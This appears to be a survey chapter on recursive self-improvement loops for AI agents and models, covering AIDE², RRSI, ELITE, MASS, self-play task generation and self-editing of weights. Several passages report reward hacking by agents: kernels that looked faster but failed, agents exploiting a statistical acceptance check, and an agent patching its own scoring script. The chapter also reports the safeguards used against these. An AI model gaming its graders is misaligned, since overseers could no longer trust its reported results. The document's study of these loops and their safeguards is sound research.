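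*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines a hyperagent as a single editable program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which modifies the program. The meta agent receives the code, the earlier results and the number of iterations left, and it may change anything in the program, including its own code. The rules for choosing parents and evaluating agents stay fixed.

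The researchers evolved hyperagents on two tasks at once: predicting whether a conference accepted a paper, and writing reward functions that train a simulated robot. During these runs, the hyperagents gave themselves a program for tracking scores and a memory for explanations and plans. In one memory entry, a hyperagent noted that an earlier correction to the paper reviewer had gone too far and suggested combining two older versions.

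To find out whether the meta agents had become better at improving agents, Zhang and colleagues moved them to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze each meta agent and let it produce up to 50 new task agents. The score is the share of grades that match those of human experts, and the table gives the median gain in five runs:

| Parts carried over from the earlier runs | Gain in score |
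|---|---|
| None | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

This is good evidence that the loop improved the meta agent in ways that carry over to other work. But the meta agent it improved on was very simple, and part of the gain came from fixing the output, because the original task agent scored zero for putting its answers in the wrong format. In a longer comparison, where the meta agents could keep changing for 200 iterations, hyperagents with earlier experience started faster, but their final score of 0.64 was not significantly higher than the 0.61 reached by those without it. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that their system's progress accelerates.

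### AIDE²

The agents so far mostly repair code or do short tasks. AIDE², which the company Weco AI described in September 2026, tries to improve an agent that does machine-learning research. Its inner loop starts with AIDE₀, a simplified version of the AIDE agent from earlier sections. In the notation of *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, agent *a* works on task *t* by the formula from the first section, proposing each solution on the basis of the earlier ones and their public scores. It continues until it has spent the task's budget b_t and then returns one solution, x̂_t. The scaffold scores that solution on hidden data, which gives the private score r_priv. The agent's grade is the average over all T tasks:

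g(a) = (1/T) Σ r_priv(x̂_t)

If an agent has private scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 on three tasks, its grade is the average, 0.70. A rewrite that scores 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8 has a grade of 0.77, so it replaces the agent even though it does worse on the first task.

In the outer loop, agents take the place of solutions and the grade takes the place of the public score:

a_k = a_out(a₀, g(a₀), …, a_{k−1}, g(a_{k−1}))

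The outer agent a_out rewrites research agents. The full algorithm is:

1. Grade the starting agent a₀, which becomes the incumbent.
2. Have a_out read the earlier agents and their grades and rewrite the incumbent's code.
3. Run the new agent on every task until it has used up each budget.
4. Score its chosen solutions on the hidden data and compute its grade.
5. Make it the incumbent if its grade is higher than the old one's.
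6. Repeat from step 2 until the planned number of agents is complete.

Each budget is a fixed sum of money, so an agent can't get a better grade by spending more, although one that wastes less can make more attempts. The private grade makes it harder for an agent to succeed by exploiting the public score. About a quarter of the graded rewrites that AIDE² rejected had beaten the incumbent on the public score.

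The tasks cover machine-learning engineering, contest-style optimization problems and improving other agents' scaffolds. The inner agents used Gemini 3 Flash, which did about as well as more expensive models within these budgets. The outer agent used Claude Opus 4.7 because proposing a rewrite costs much less than grading it.

The main run took eight days and produced 100 agents, including the first. It accepted seven rewrites, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. AIDE_human, Weco's commercial research agent, which was developed over two years, had a grade of 0.749. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites.

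The number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence of progress. By the earlier calculation for lucky scores, a loop would accept about four of 100 equally good agents by chance. The grade is also noisy, because both the agent's search and the test of its solution vary between runs. Results on tasks not used for selection are better evidence.

### How the discovered agent works

The final incumbent is AIDE₈₅, named after the step that produced it. AIDE₀ always improves its best program, so nearly all its solutions can descend from one draft. AIDE₈₅ labels each draft with one of five strategies: conservative, aggressive rewrite, ensemble, tuned specialist, or robust and simple. Programs derived from a draft keep its label. At each step, the agent chooses a strategy and improves the best program with that label. It makes 70 percent of these choices with UCB1 and the rest with a random draw that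 favors high-scoring strategies.

Every five steps, AIDE₈₅ also takes the best program overall and develops it under a different strategy. This can help when progress stalls, because the agent tries a new direction without giving up its best solution.

AIDE₈₅ also puts less history in its prompts. AIDE₀ includes every earlier program and its output, while AIDE₈₅ uses a short summary of the starting program and recent candidates. By the end of a run, AIDE₈₅'s prompts were typically 7 times shorter than AIDE₀'s on MLE-Bench and about 50 times shorter on two other benchmarks. Shorter prompts cost less, so the same budget can pay for more attempts. But the original AIDE already used a summary, so this improvement partly restores a feature that AIDE₀ lacked.

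The agent also has a failure memory. If at least 15 percent of its programs crash, it includes up to three recurring error messages in the prompts for new drafts and improvements. If crashes are rarer, it leaves the messages out to save space.

Some of the other changes are less useful. AIDE₈₅ contains a rule meant to avoid choosing a program that scored well by luck, but when the researchers replayed the rule on finished runs, it never changed which program was chosen. They find the discovered agents complex and cannot tell which parts produce the gains.

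On one task, the hidden scoring script failed completely if a single test case crashed, and AIDE₈₅ included a patch that prevented this. The patch was legitimate, but some of the rise in the grade may come from more reliable scoring and not from better research. It also shows that an agent's code could affect how the agent is scored, which would be dangerous with a patch designed to cheat.

The rejected rewrites include several methods that work elsewhere. Island populations lowered the grade by 0.021 compared with the incumbent, and tournaments judged by a language model lowered it by 0.090. Most of these ideas were tried only once or a few times, so a low grade could be due to a poor implementation or bad luck.

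### Results on other tasks

The researchers compared four agents on benchmarks that the loop had never used. AIDE₄₇ is the incumbent from about halfway through the run. Higher is better in every row:

| Benchmark | AIDE₀ | AIDE₄₇ | AIDE₈₅ | AIDE_human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (contest optimization), rating | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (Kaggle competitions), percentile | 67.8 | 73.0 | 72.2 | 70.8 |
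| FML-Bench (research code), improvement | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather model), gain in skill | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.40 |

Both discovered agents beat AIDE₀ on all four benchmarks, so the improvement is not just luck or overfitting to the selection tasks. AIDE₈₅ has a large lead over AIDE_human on ALE-Bench, but the two are effectively tied on FML-Bench, and the gap on MLE-Bench is only slightly larger than its standard error. The weather result comes from a single task, but it is striking because the selection tasks included nothing similar. AIDE₄₇ and AIDE₈₅ found the same kind of numerical change in all three of their runs, while the other agents found a comparable one at most once.

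AIDE₄₇ did about as well as AIDE₈₅ on three of the four benchmarks, so the second half of the run raised the grade but brought little clear benefit elsewhere.

The better scaffold also helped other models, but not in every case. On ALE-Bench with a larger budget, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 with AIDE₈₅, higher than the 1,796 that Claude Fable 5, a much stronger model, scored with AIDE₀. On MLE-Bench, switching Fable 5 from AIDE₀ to AIDE₈₅ made no clear difference.

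Reward hacking also became less common. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* measured it by having the agents write faster kernels, the small programs that carry out a neural network's calculations on a graphics processor. The agents saw how fast each kernel ran on its own. The researchers then put the kernels into real training programs and counted it as reward hacking if a kernel that had looked faster crashed or lost more than half of its speedup. The rate fell from 55 percent for AIDE₀ to 39 percent for AIDE₄₇ and 32 percent for AIDE₈₅. AIDE_human had the same rate as AIDE₄₇.

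This is a drop from 21 to 12 of the 38 cases, and AIDE₈₅ leads AIDE_human by only three. Like the gap in SpecBench, the measure also counts honest failures. One possible cause of the drop is an instruction in AIDE₈₅'s prompts to prefer solutions that generalize to hidden data, but the experiment did not test the changes separately.

### The ignition test

A better research agent may not be better at improving research agents. The ignition test is to put a discovered agent in charge of the outer loop and see whether it is. If the new agent finds improvements faster than the agent that discovered it, each round could make the next more productive.

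The researchers ran the outer loop six more times, for 50 steps each, always starting with AIDE₄₇ as the agent to improve. AIDE₄₇ also wrote the code changes in three of the runs, and AIDE_human wrote them in the other three. The average final grade was 0.780 for the runs where AIDE₄₇ wrote the changes and 0.782 for those where AIDE_human did. The AIDE₄₇ runs came close to their final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the AIDE_human runs, but results varied too much between runs for either comparison to be conclusive. More runs would have been too expensive.

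The result does show that a discovered agent can drive the loop without any obvious loss of performance. The test compared it with a strong agent that people had developed over two years. That is a harder standard than in the test of hyperagents, which compared an evolved meta agent with its own simple ancestor.

The test was necessary because AIDE_human wrote every rewrite in the main run. The systems in this section differ in how far an accepted change affects the writer of the next one:

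| System | Who writes the next version | Can an accepted change improve the writer? |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The parent agent | Yes, except for the routine that suggests changes |
| Hyperagents | The parent agent | Yes, including that routine |
| AIDE², main run | AIDE_human | No |
| AIDE², ignition test | AIDE₄₇ or AIDE_human | No, the writer stays the same for all 50 steps |

The main run does not meet the stricter test from the first section, which requires a kept change to alter how the system produces the next improvement. It is better described as one research agent improving another of similar design. Weco calls the run recursive because each accepted rewrite becomes the code that the next step edits, but this is true of any loop that builds on its best version so far, including autoresearch. The ignition test completes one turn of a recursive process, because an agent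 that the loop produced goes on to run the loop. For the process to continue, someone would have to put the best new agent in charge after each run. Weco's researchers propose doing so only when the new agent runs the loop better than the old one, and they have not yet shown that any new agent does.

### Changes that work beyond the benchmark

An outer loop can overfit in the same way as an inner one. For example, a rewrite might add advice that fits only the legal documents in the test set. Xia, Han and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this in *RRSI* (regularized recursive self-improvement) by restricting which changes the loop can propose and accept. Regularization methods discourage a model from fitting its training data too closely.

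A language model acting as a critic checks each proposed edit before it is tested and rejects any that contain task names, answers or other details specific to the benchmark. Rejected edits never receive a score, so a high score can't lead the loop to keep them or propose more like them.

RRSI also limits the number of separate edits in a proposal. In round *t* of T, the limit is

b_t = b_min + (b_max − b_min) × ½(1 + cos(πt/T))

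rounded to a whole number. With a maximum of 5 and a minimum of 1, the limit starts at 5, falls to 3 halfway through and ends at 1. Large combinations are possible early on, while later results are easier to trace to a single edit. If progress stalls, the loop reserves part of this limit for components that it has not yet changed.

Further rules apply after the test. Xia and colleagues first run the original agent several times to estimate the noise δ. A new version can't replace the incumbent if it scores more than δ below the best result so far, so the agent cannot slowly get worse through a series of small losses. If the score rises by ΔS, which must be more than δ for this rule to apply, the agent's relative token use may rise by at most

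ΔC ≤ β₀ + β₁ΔS

where β₀ and β₁ are fixed constants. A larger gain therefore justifies a larger increase in cost. Components that stop contributing become candidates for removal.

In the main comparison, each method evolved a scaffold for Claude Opus 4.8 on 120 legal tasks. The researchers then tested the scaffolds on three other benchmarks of office and professional work:

| Version | Legal tasks used in the search | Average on three other benchmarks |
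|---|---|---|
| Original scaffold | 89.4 | 39.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 93.0 | 40.6 |
| Loop without the restrictions | 92.8 | 40.3 |
| RRSI without limits on proposals | 90.7 | 41.9 |
| RRSI without limits on acceptance | 91.5 | 41.0 |
| Full RRSI | 90.5 | 43.6 |

RRSI made the smallest gain on the tasks it used for selection and the largest gain on other tasks. The restrictions on proposals and acceptance both contributed, but Xia and colleagues removed them in groups, so the table does not show how much the critic helps by itself. RRSI's scaffold used 36 percent fewer tokens per task than the unrestricted loop's scaffold, but more than the original.

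The gains on unseen coding tasks were smaller. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, RRSI raised the score by 14.1 points on Terminal-Bench, the coding benchmark it used for selection, but by only 2.2 points on SWE-bench Verified. With Claude Opus 4.8, the gains were 6.0 and 1.8 points. Opus 4.8 already solved 82.0 percent of SWE-bench Verified with the original scaffold, far more than the Darwin Gödel Machine reached in 2025, so a new scaffold had less room to improve the score.

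Independent results are less favorable. In the cost comparison by Zhang, Li and Wang, RRSI beat the unchanged agent by more than about one point in only one of four settings, and did worse in another.

### Improvement without task scores

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) removes task scores from the search so that the loop can't overfit to them. Its method, ELITE, relies instead on the model's ability to read code and judge which changes belong together.

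In each generation, the model looks for weaknesses in the current agent and writes seven proposals. ELITE carries out each one separately, producing seven sibling versions of the same parent. Automatic checks remove versions that do not run, lack a required interface or change forbidden files. The model compares the remaining siblings and looks for changes that complement, duplicate or conflict with each other, and any that are incomplete or needlessly complex. It then writes a new version of the parent that combines the compatible changes. If this version fails a stricter set of checks, the parent stays in place.

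In one generation, one sibling had learned to read a command's complete output, and another reported the exit code, which shows whether the command succeeded. The merged agent did both. A loop that selects a single sibling would have lost one of these changes or had to find it again later.

Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the same starting agent. The two older methods selected agents by their scores on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench. The figures are success rates, averaged over three runs of each method:

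| Method | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Task tests in the search | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | none | none |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 810 | 43.2 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 800 | 15.7 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 0 | 4.9 |

The SWE-bench Pro column favors the older methods because it uses the same 60 tasks that guided their search. On the other two benchmarks, the older methods ended close to where they started, while ELITE improved on both. ELITE was cheaper, at about $8 per run compared with $45 and $30 for the older methods. With another model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE again did worst of the three on SWE-bench Pro and best on the other two benchmarks, but the older methods had only one run each.

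Variations on ELITE show more directly what happens when scores guide the choice:

| Version | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |
| Keep the sibling with the best score | 91.7% | 70.0% | 62.0% |
| Keep the sibling that a model prefers | 83.3% | 68.0% | 64.0% |
| Implement all seven proposals at once | 78.3% | 72.0% | 66.0% |
| ELITE without the automatic checks | 59.4% | 51.3% | 45.3% |

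Selecting by score gave the best result on the benchmark that supplied the scores and worse results on the other two. This fits the pattern in RRSI's results, although the three middle rows come from single runs. The last row shows that ELITE still needs some outside feedback, since the final agents were worse than the starting one without checks that the code runs.

ELITE may work so well here because the starting agent had obvious weaknesses. After one run, Ren and colleagues tested the seven siblings from its first successful generation. Six scored between 76.7 and 83.3 percent on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 60.0 percent for their parent, and the seventh scored 3.3 percent. Almost any sensible change was therefore enough to produce most of the total gain. The merged version scored 81.7 percent, higher than five of the seven siblings.

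The next four accepted updates raised the score by only 5 points in total, with two drops along the way. ELITE could not detect those drops, because a version can pass every automatic check and still perform worse. ELITE also made progress from a stronger starting point, the established open-source agent mini-swe-agent with Claude Opus 5.5. It raised the success rate on SWE-bench Pro from 71.7 to 83.3 percent in ten rounds and improved results on the other two benchmarks.

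## Loops that retrain the model on its own runs

ELITE and the other outer loops improve the code around a model whose weights stay fixed. A loop can also train the model on records of its own work. If an agent has learned to check date columns before it fits a forecast, training can turn this into a habit that needs no room in the prompt and can carry over to tasks that look quite different. But if training instills a bad habit, nobody can simply delete it as they could a line in a note.

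### From attempts to new weights

The cycle has four steps:

1. A person, a program or the model itself sets some tasks.
2. The model attempts each task several times.
3. A filter keeps the better attempts.
4. Training makes the kept attempts more probable, and the updated model starts the next round.

Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, count such a loop as self-improvement if it runs without continuous human supervision, even if it uses outside verifiers or teacher models.

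The filter determines what the model learns. If approach *k* makes up a share p_k of the attempts and the filter keeps a fraction q_k of them, its share of the training data is

p_k q_k / Σ p_j q_j

Suppose a model uses approach A in 80 percent of its attempts and approach B in 20 percent. If B works more often, and the filter therefore keeps 90 percent of B attempts and 50 percent of A attempts, B's share of the kept attempts rises to 31 percent. If a judge wrongly scores A higher and reverses those rates, B's share falls to 12 percent. A filter that keeps everything leaves B's share at 20 percent, so the model learns nothing about which approach is better.

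The simplest training method, supervised fine-tuning, lowers the model's loss on the text of the kept attempts. Reinforcement learning also uses the failures. In GRPO, a common version, each attempt's reward r_j becomes an advantage:

A_j = (r_j − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. These loops therefore need tasks that the model can solve only some of the time.

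### Multi-Agent Self-Supervision

*Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies the cycle to open-ended research, where no program can check the whole result. In its method, MASS, copies of one model work as a team. On a finance task, one copy might prepare the data, another look for trading signals and a third test them on past prices.

A workflow is a text that gives each member of the team a role, instructions and an output contract, which specifies what the member must report back. It also sets the order in which an orchestrator, another copy of the model, calls the members. One cycle of MASS has two stages.

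In the first stage, the weights stay fixed while the model searches for a better workflow for each task. It runs a workflow, compares the resulting files with those from the best workflow so far, and keeps the better workflow. It then uses its own written feedback to propose the next one, paying particular attention to the contracts and the order of calls.

In the second stage, the model runs the best workflow for each task 18 times. It compares the results in pairs, and a Bradley–Terry model, which is related to Elo ratings, ranks them from these comparisons. The researchers train the model on the top 15 runs and use the 16th to help decide when to stop training. Before training, they delete the workflow from the orchestrator's prompt so that the model learns to organize a team from the task alone.

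Lee and colleagues started with Qwen3.6-27B and tasks in finance, robotics and pharmacy. The first cycle used 119 runs from eight tasks, and training took about 19 hours on six GPUs, not counting the search for workflows. The retrained model then took over as worker, judge and workflow writer for the second cycle.

The model learned to delegate without being told. Given only the task, the original model delegated work in 1 of 110 runs, the model trained for one cycle in 48, and the model trained for two cycles in 87. On three private tasks kept out of training, outside judges preferred the once-trained model's work to the original's in 53.9 percent of verdicts, and the twice-trained model's work to the original's in 69.9 percent. The 53.9 percent figure is weak evidence, because the once-trained model won a majority on only one of the three tasks.

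The original model could already delegate, though. When Lee and colleagues told both models to form a team, the original delegated every time, and the once-trained model's win rate across 11 tasks was 53.5 percent, compared with 62.4 percent without that instruction. Much of the first cycle's gain therefore came from delegating by default, which a general instruction could also have produced.

MASS meets the stricter test from the first section, because the retrained model writes and judges the next round's workflows. Some evidence suggests that it also writes better ones. The original model carried out workflows found by search before and after one round of training, and judges preferred the results of the later workflows in 64 percent of comparisons. However, the tasks included the eight used in training, and the retrained model had also supplied the runs and feedback that guided its search.

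### Who graded the improvement

The headline result is that two cycles raised the score per output token by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6 on four open-ended benchmarks. Inside the loop, the model graded itself. For the final results, Lee and colleagues used outside graders whose verdicts never entered the training, so the model could not learn to please them directly. The first four rows are the open-ended benchmarks:

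| Benchmark | Grader | Original | After two cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLR-Bench (research papers, out of 10) | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.58 | 2.40 |
| AstaBench (research reports, share of checklist) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.053 | 0.067 |
| ScienceAgentBench (scientific programs) | Program | 28.8% | 31.7% |
| DSBench (data modeling) | Program with hidden labels | 0.473 | 0.482 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | Hidden tests | 37.5% | 35.2% |
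| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Hidden tests | 62.6% | 61.1% |

The two largest relative gains are on the benchmarks graded by language models, and they came from the model finishing more tasks. On MLR-Bench, where a missing paper scores zero, the original model delivered 31 of 60 papers and the twice-trained model delivered 50. The average score of a delivered paper fell slightly, from 3.07 to 2.88. AstaBench shows the same pattern, with delivered reports rising from 60 to 91 of 120. The later averages include tasks that the original model never finished, so they don't prove that quality fell, but they give no sign that it rose. Finishing more tasks is still a useful improvement, and it depends little on a judge's taste.

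The changes are small and mixed on the benchmarks that programs graded. ScienceAgentBench rose by 2.9 percentage points, while the two coding benchmarks fell by 2.3 and 1.5. These changes are somewhat larger than the standard deviation between trials, but each score is an average of only three trials. The DSBench score rose by only 2 percent, well within that variation, so most of its gain per token must come from shorter output. MASS therefore made the model use fewer tokens and finish more often, but there is little evidence that it improved the model's research. Teamwork does not explain the public results well either, since none of the 180 runs on MLR-Bench delegated any work.

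### Models that set their own tasks

For MASS, people had GPT-5.5 write the tasks. *Absolute Zero* (2025) removes this step for programming. One model proposes tasks and solves them, and a Python interpreter supplies the answers. For example, the model might write a program that sorts a list and doubles each number, with the input [3, 1]. The interpreter runs it and returns [2, 6]. The model can then be asked to predict the output, find an input that gives this output, or reconstruct a program from examples. The answer is correct even if the task is dull, because the interpreter computed it.

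*R-Zero* (2025) does not use an interpreter. One copy of a model, the Challenger, writes questions, and another, the Solver, answers each question several times. The Solver's most common answer becomes the label it trains on. The Challenger gets a higher reward for questions on which the Solver's answers disagree, which keeps the questions hard enough to be useful. After three rounds, Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on mathematics benchmarks had risen by 6.49 points.

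But the questions best suited to training are also those where a vote is least reliable. Suppose the Solver votes nine times on a question with two plausible answers. If it picks the right one 60 percent of the time, the majority is right in 73 percent of cases, but if it does so 40 percent of the time, the majority is right in only 27 percent. Training on a wrong majority strengthens the mistake. As the Challenger finds harder questions, more of them fall into the second case. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the accuracy of R-Zero's labels fell from 79 to 63 percent over three rounds.

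*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) found that R-Zero's benchmark scores peaked after the second round and then declined. Bad labels are a likely cause but perhaps not the only one, since *G-Zero* (2026), which learns from comparisons between answers instead of a vote, also peaked after the second round.

J-Zero adds a judge and trains it along with the Challenger and Solver. To avoid training the judge on its own judgments, Chu and colleagues pair answers so that one should be better because of how the loop produced it. The Solver's answer should be better than the Challenger's, since only the Solver is trained to answer. An answer assembled from solved subtasks should be better than one written in a single attempt.

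When Claude Opus 4.8 checked these assumptions, it agreed with the labels on the first kind of pair 88 percent of the time at the start and about 66 percent later. It agreed with those on the second kind only 21 percent of the time in the first round, so most of those labels were probably wrong. Its agreement rose to 70 to 80 percent once the Solver could handle the subtasks.

J-Zero kept improving for all ten rounds that Chu and colleagues ran. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the average score rose from 44.9 to 54.4 on tasks with checkable answers and from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended ones. When the judge was frozen, progress leveled off after about three rounds, and the final scores were 52.7 and 16.4. The judge starts as an existing reward model already trained on preference data to tell good answers from bad ones, so the "from Zero Data" in the paper's title does not apply to the judge.

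In other successors, the model sets itself tasks that involve web search (*Dr. Zero*, 2026), images that it draws with code (*MM-Zero*, 2026) or long documents (*LongZero*, 2026).

### Why a model's own output can make it worse

Training on unfiltered output is harmful even if every attempt is honest work. Suppose a model uses a rare but valuable method in 1 percent of its attempts, and the next version trains on 100 of them. The chance that none of the 100 contains the method is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. A model that copied this sample exactly would never use the method again. In this idealized case, the probability H that two random attempts use different methods changes on average as follows, with *n* attempts per round:

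H_new = (1 − 1/n) H_old

With 100 attempts per round, only 37 percent of the original variety remains after 100 rounds. Random errors also enter the training data, and later versions learn them as if they were correct. Researchers call this decline model collapse.

A filter can raise average quality but does not by itself preserve variety. When Si and colleagues trained a model on accurate scores, it proposed the same two simple ideas more and more often. A filter that makes the same mistakes as the model is worse, because it keeps the confident errors and discards the correct answers that contradict them.

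The best protection is a signal that does not depend on the model's current beliefs. In *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models*, a checker verifies each claim in a structured description of an image, then ordinary code writes questions about the description and computes the answers. *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (2026) trains a separate classifier to judge the reasoning as well as the answer, since a correct answer can follow from a faulty argument.

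A few human examples can also help. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) puts them in the Challenger's prompt and selects questions of medium difficulty. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), the model starts with a small set of easy problems with known answers and labels harder ones itself. The quality of its labels rose over three rounds, whereas in R-Zero it fell. With known answers for 10 percent of the data, the model beat ordinary reinforcement learning that used known answers for all of it.

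New problems matter as well as correct answers. *RemoteZero* (2026) trains a model to find places in satellite images. Over six rounds on the same data, the model's test accuracy rose from 63.2 to 71.3 percent and had nearly leveled off. The model kept improving when the pool of questions was repeatedly doubled.

### Editing the weights directly

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, November 2026) showed that a model can change its weights without any training. The researchers gave the open model Qwen3.5-27B access to its own weights and its graded answers to practice math problems. The model could write Python code to edit the weights and compare the edited model with the original, but the software blocked every training method.

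Most of the model's lost marks came from answers that ran out of tokens, sometimes because it repeated one sentence until the limit. One of its edits used the formula

W_new = W − αuuᵀW

Here W is a matrix that produces part of a layer's output, and u is a unit vector along which the model's internal states differ between finished and unfinished answers. The edit shrinks the output's component along u by the fraction α. With α = 0.05 and u = (1, 0), it changes an output of (3, 4) to (2.85, 4). The edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2 to 58.3 percent.

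Fan and colleagues then ran eight sessions in which the model had to test its edit on reserved problems before submitting it. The model withdrew in five sessions and submitted an edit in the other three. These edits reached 57.8, 61.3 and 63.8 percent. The best one added 0.5 to one setting, the time-step bias, in 48 layers.

That edit also cut the share of answers that ran out of tokens from 33.6 to 26.1 percent. Among answers that finished, accuracy was about 86 percent both before and after the edit (57.2 / 66.4 and 63.8 / 73.9), so a higher token limit might have brought some of the same gain.

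The abstract describes each edit as "improving on the last", but every session started from the original weights, so the three results are separate attempts. They came out in rising order, which would happen by chance one time in six. Nobody has yet shown that an edited model can find a further improvement to itself.

The same model partly repaired a copy of itself in which the researchers had overwritten part of one matrix with noise. The damaged copy solved none of 200 problems. The model located the matrix and limited its extreme values, which raised accuracy to 33.0 percent, compared with 58.5 percent for the undamaged model. Smaller models in the same family could do neither task. The 9B version submitted an edit to its own weights that lowered its accuracy from 47.5 percent to zero. It had tested the edit only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests could not reveal a drop in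 accuracy.

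## Where these loops work today

Most of the loops that set records or finished large projects in 2026 use a fixed agent to improve a work product, such as a training program, a GPU kernel or a mathematical proof. The loops in the last two sections instead change the agent's code or the model's weights.

Much of the evidence comes from the companies that run these loops. Some publish scores that outsiders can check. Others report how much of their code AI writes, which is weak evidence of a loop because engineers may have requested, tested and corrected all of it.

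### Training programs and GPU kernels

Recursive is a company that aims to build AI that improves itself. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that runs the whole loop on many lines of research at once and combines the promising ones. Before it accepts a gain, it checks for reward hacking and luck. In June 2026 the company announced records on three benchmarks:

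| Benchmark | Score | Previous best | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| nanochat autoresearch | Bits per byte after five minutes of training on one GPU (lower is better) | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Seconds of training until the validation loss reaches 3.28 (lower is better) | 79.7 | 77.5 |
| SOL-ExecBench | Average over 235 GPU kernels, where 1.0 is the estimated optimum (higher is better) | 0.699 | 0.754 |

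The first benchmark is Karpathy's task. The previous best came from autoresearch@home, a project in which several dozen people and hundreds of their agents worked on the task together. Before comparing programs, Recursive removed minor reward hacks from the community's program and averaged its score over ten random seeds. The community's program needs about 1.3 times as much training time as Recursive's to match the result of Karpathy's original overnight run.

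In a second experiment, the system started from a much weaker program, a plain language model with a standard training method. It lowered the score from 1.059 to 0.9344, slightly better than the community's best. The best programs combined changes to the architecture, the optimizer, the compiler settings and several other parts. Recursive acknowledges that the underlying models may already have learned the techniques the community used, so the system may not have rediscovered them independently. The experiment does show that a loop can assemble a competitive program from a poor start.

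Recursive's 2.2-second gain on the speedrun was large for a single entry, on a record that people had been lowering for two years. In *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026), a Yale student describes how three classmates ran dozens of failed experiments before they cut the record by 0.6 seconds, to 81.2, in May. Other entries had lowered it another 1.5 seconds, to 79.7, by June 11, when Recursive published its result. Recursive's gain was similar in size to what the community achieves in a few weeks.

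Recursive's staff protected the evaluators against cheating and chose benchmarks with clear metrics, little noise and fast experiments. The three records therefore do not show how the system would do on a research problem without these advantages. The company measured the scores itself, but it released material from the runs for others to inspect. None of the three benchmarks tests the larger claim that Recursive's Socher makes in Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI*, that closing the loop properly would "automate the scientific method itself".

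### An outside test of 18 models

For *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, the AI company Prime Intellect ran 153 unattended loops with 18 models on another version of the NanoGPT speedrun, one that counts training steps instead of seconds. Each agent had eight GPUs and no internet access. It received the training program, a rulebook and an instruction never to stop or ask for help.

The starting program needed 3,290 steps to reach a loss of 3.28, and the human record was 2,600. Prime Intellect measured how much of that gap each agent closed:

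share closed = (3,290 − steps) / (3,290 − 2,600)

The table shows the best run for some of the models:

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Final steps | Share closed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 |
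| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 |

Fable 5 had closed about 41 percent of the gap after one day and needed another week to double that. Fable 5 and Opus 5 also came first when Prime Intellect compared the models at equal time, number of experiments or number of tokens, so Fable 5's long run does not explain its lead. These are best results rather than typical ones, because for most models Prime Intellect started at least three runs, picked the best after 24 hours and let it continue if it looked promising.

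To claim a record, an agent had to train its program eight times from fixed seeds. A script that the agent could not edit accepted the claim only if the average loss was below 3.27859. This is 0.00141 below the target of 3.28, a margin that leaves about a one in a thousand chance of a program passing by luck. That implies a standard deviation of about 0.0013 for a single run. Prime Intellect introduced these rules because agents in earlier tests had exploited the statistical check, for instance by adjusting how many runs they averaged. This time a separate model audited the runs every hour and found no cheating in hundreds of reports.

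Most of the models found similar ideas but differed in how they tested them. Weaker models gave up an idea after one bad run or took their own bugs as evidence against it. Grok 4.5 twice dropped a useful kind of normalization because of its own scaling error in the code. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments on three seeds. They also retried failed ideas after the program had changed, since a setting that once did nothing might now help. Opus 5 set a new record this way. Once single changes had stopped helping, Fable 5 tried pairs of changes that each made the program worse alone but improved it together.

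Some agents also found ways to measure more precisely. The rulebook's estimate of the noise between runs was too high, and in 62 of about 100 runs the agent measured the noise itself. In 42 runs, the agent discovered that the same program with the same seed gives slightly different losses, because GPUs do not repeat calculations exactly. This noise is much smaller than the noise between seeds, so an agent that knows this can detect smaller differences between two programs by comparing them on the same seed, without using more compute.

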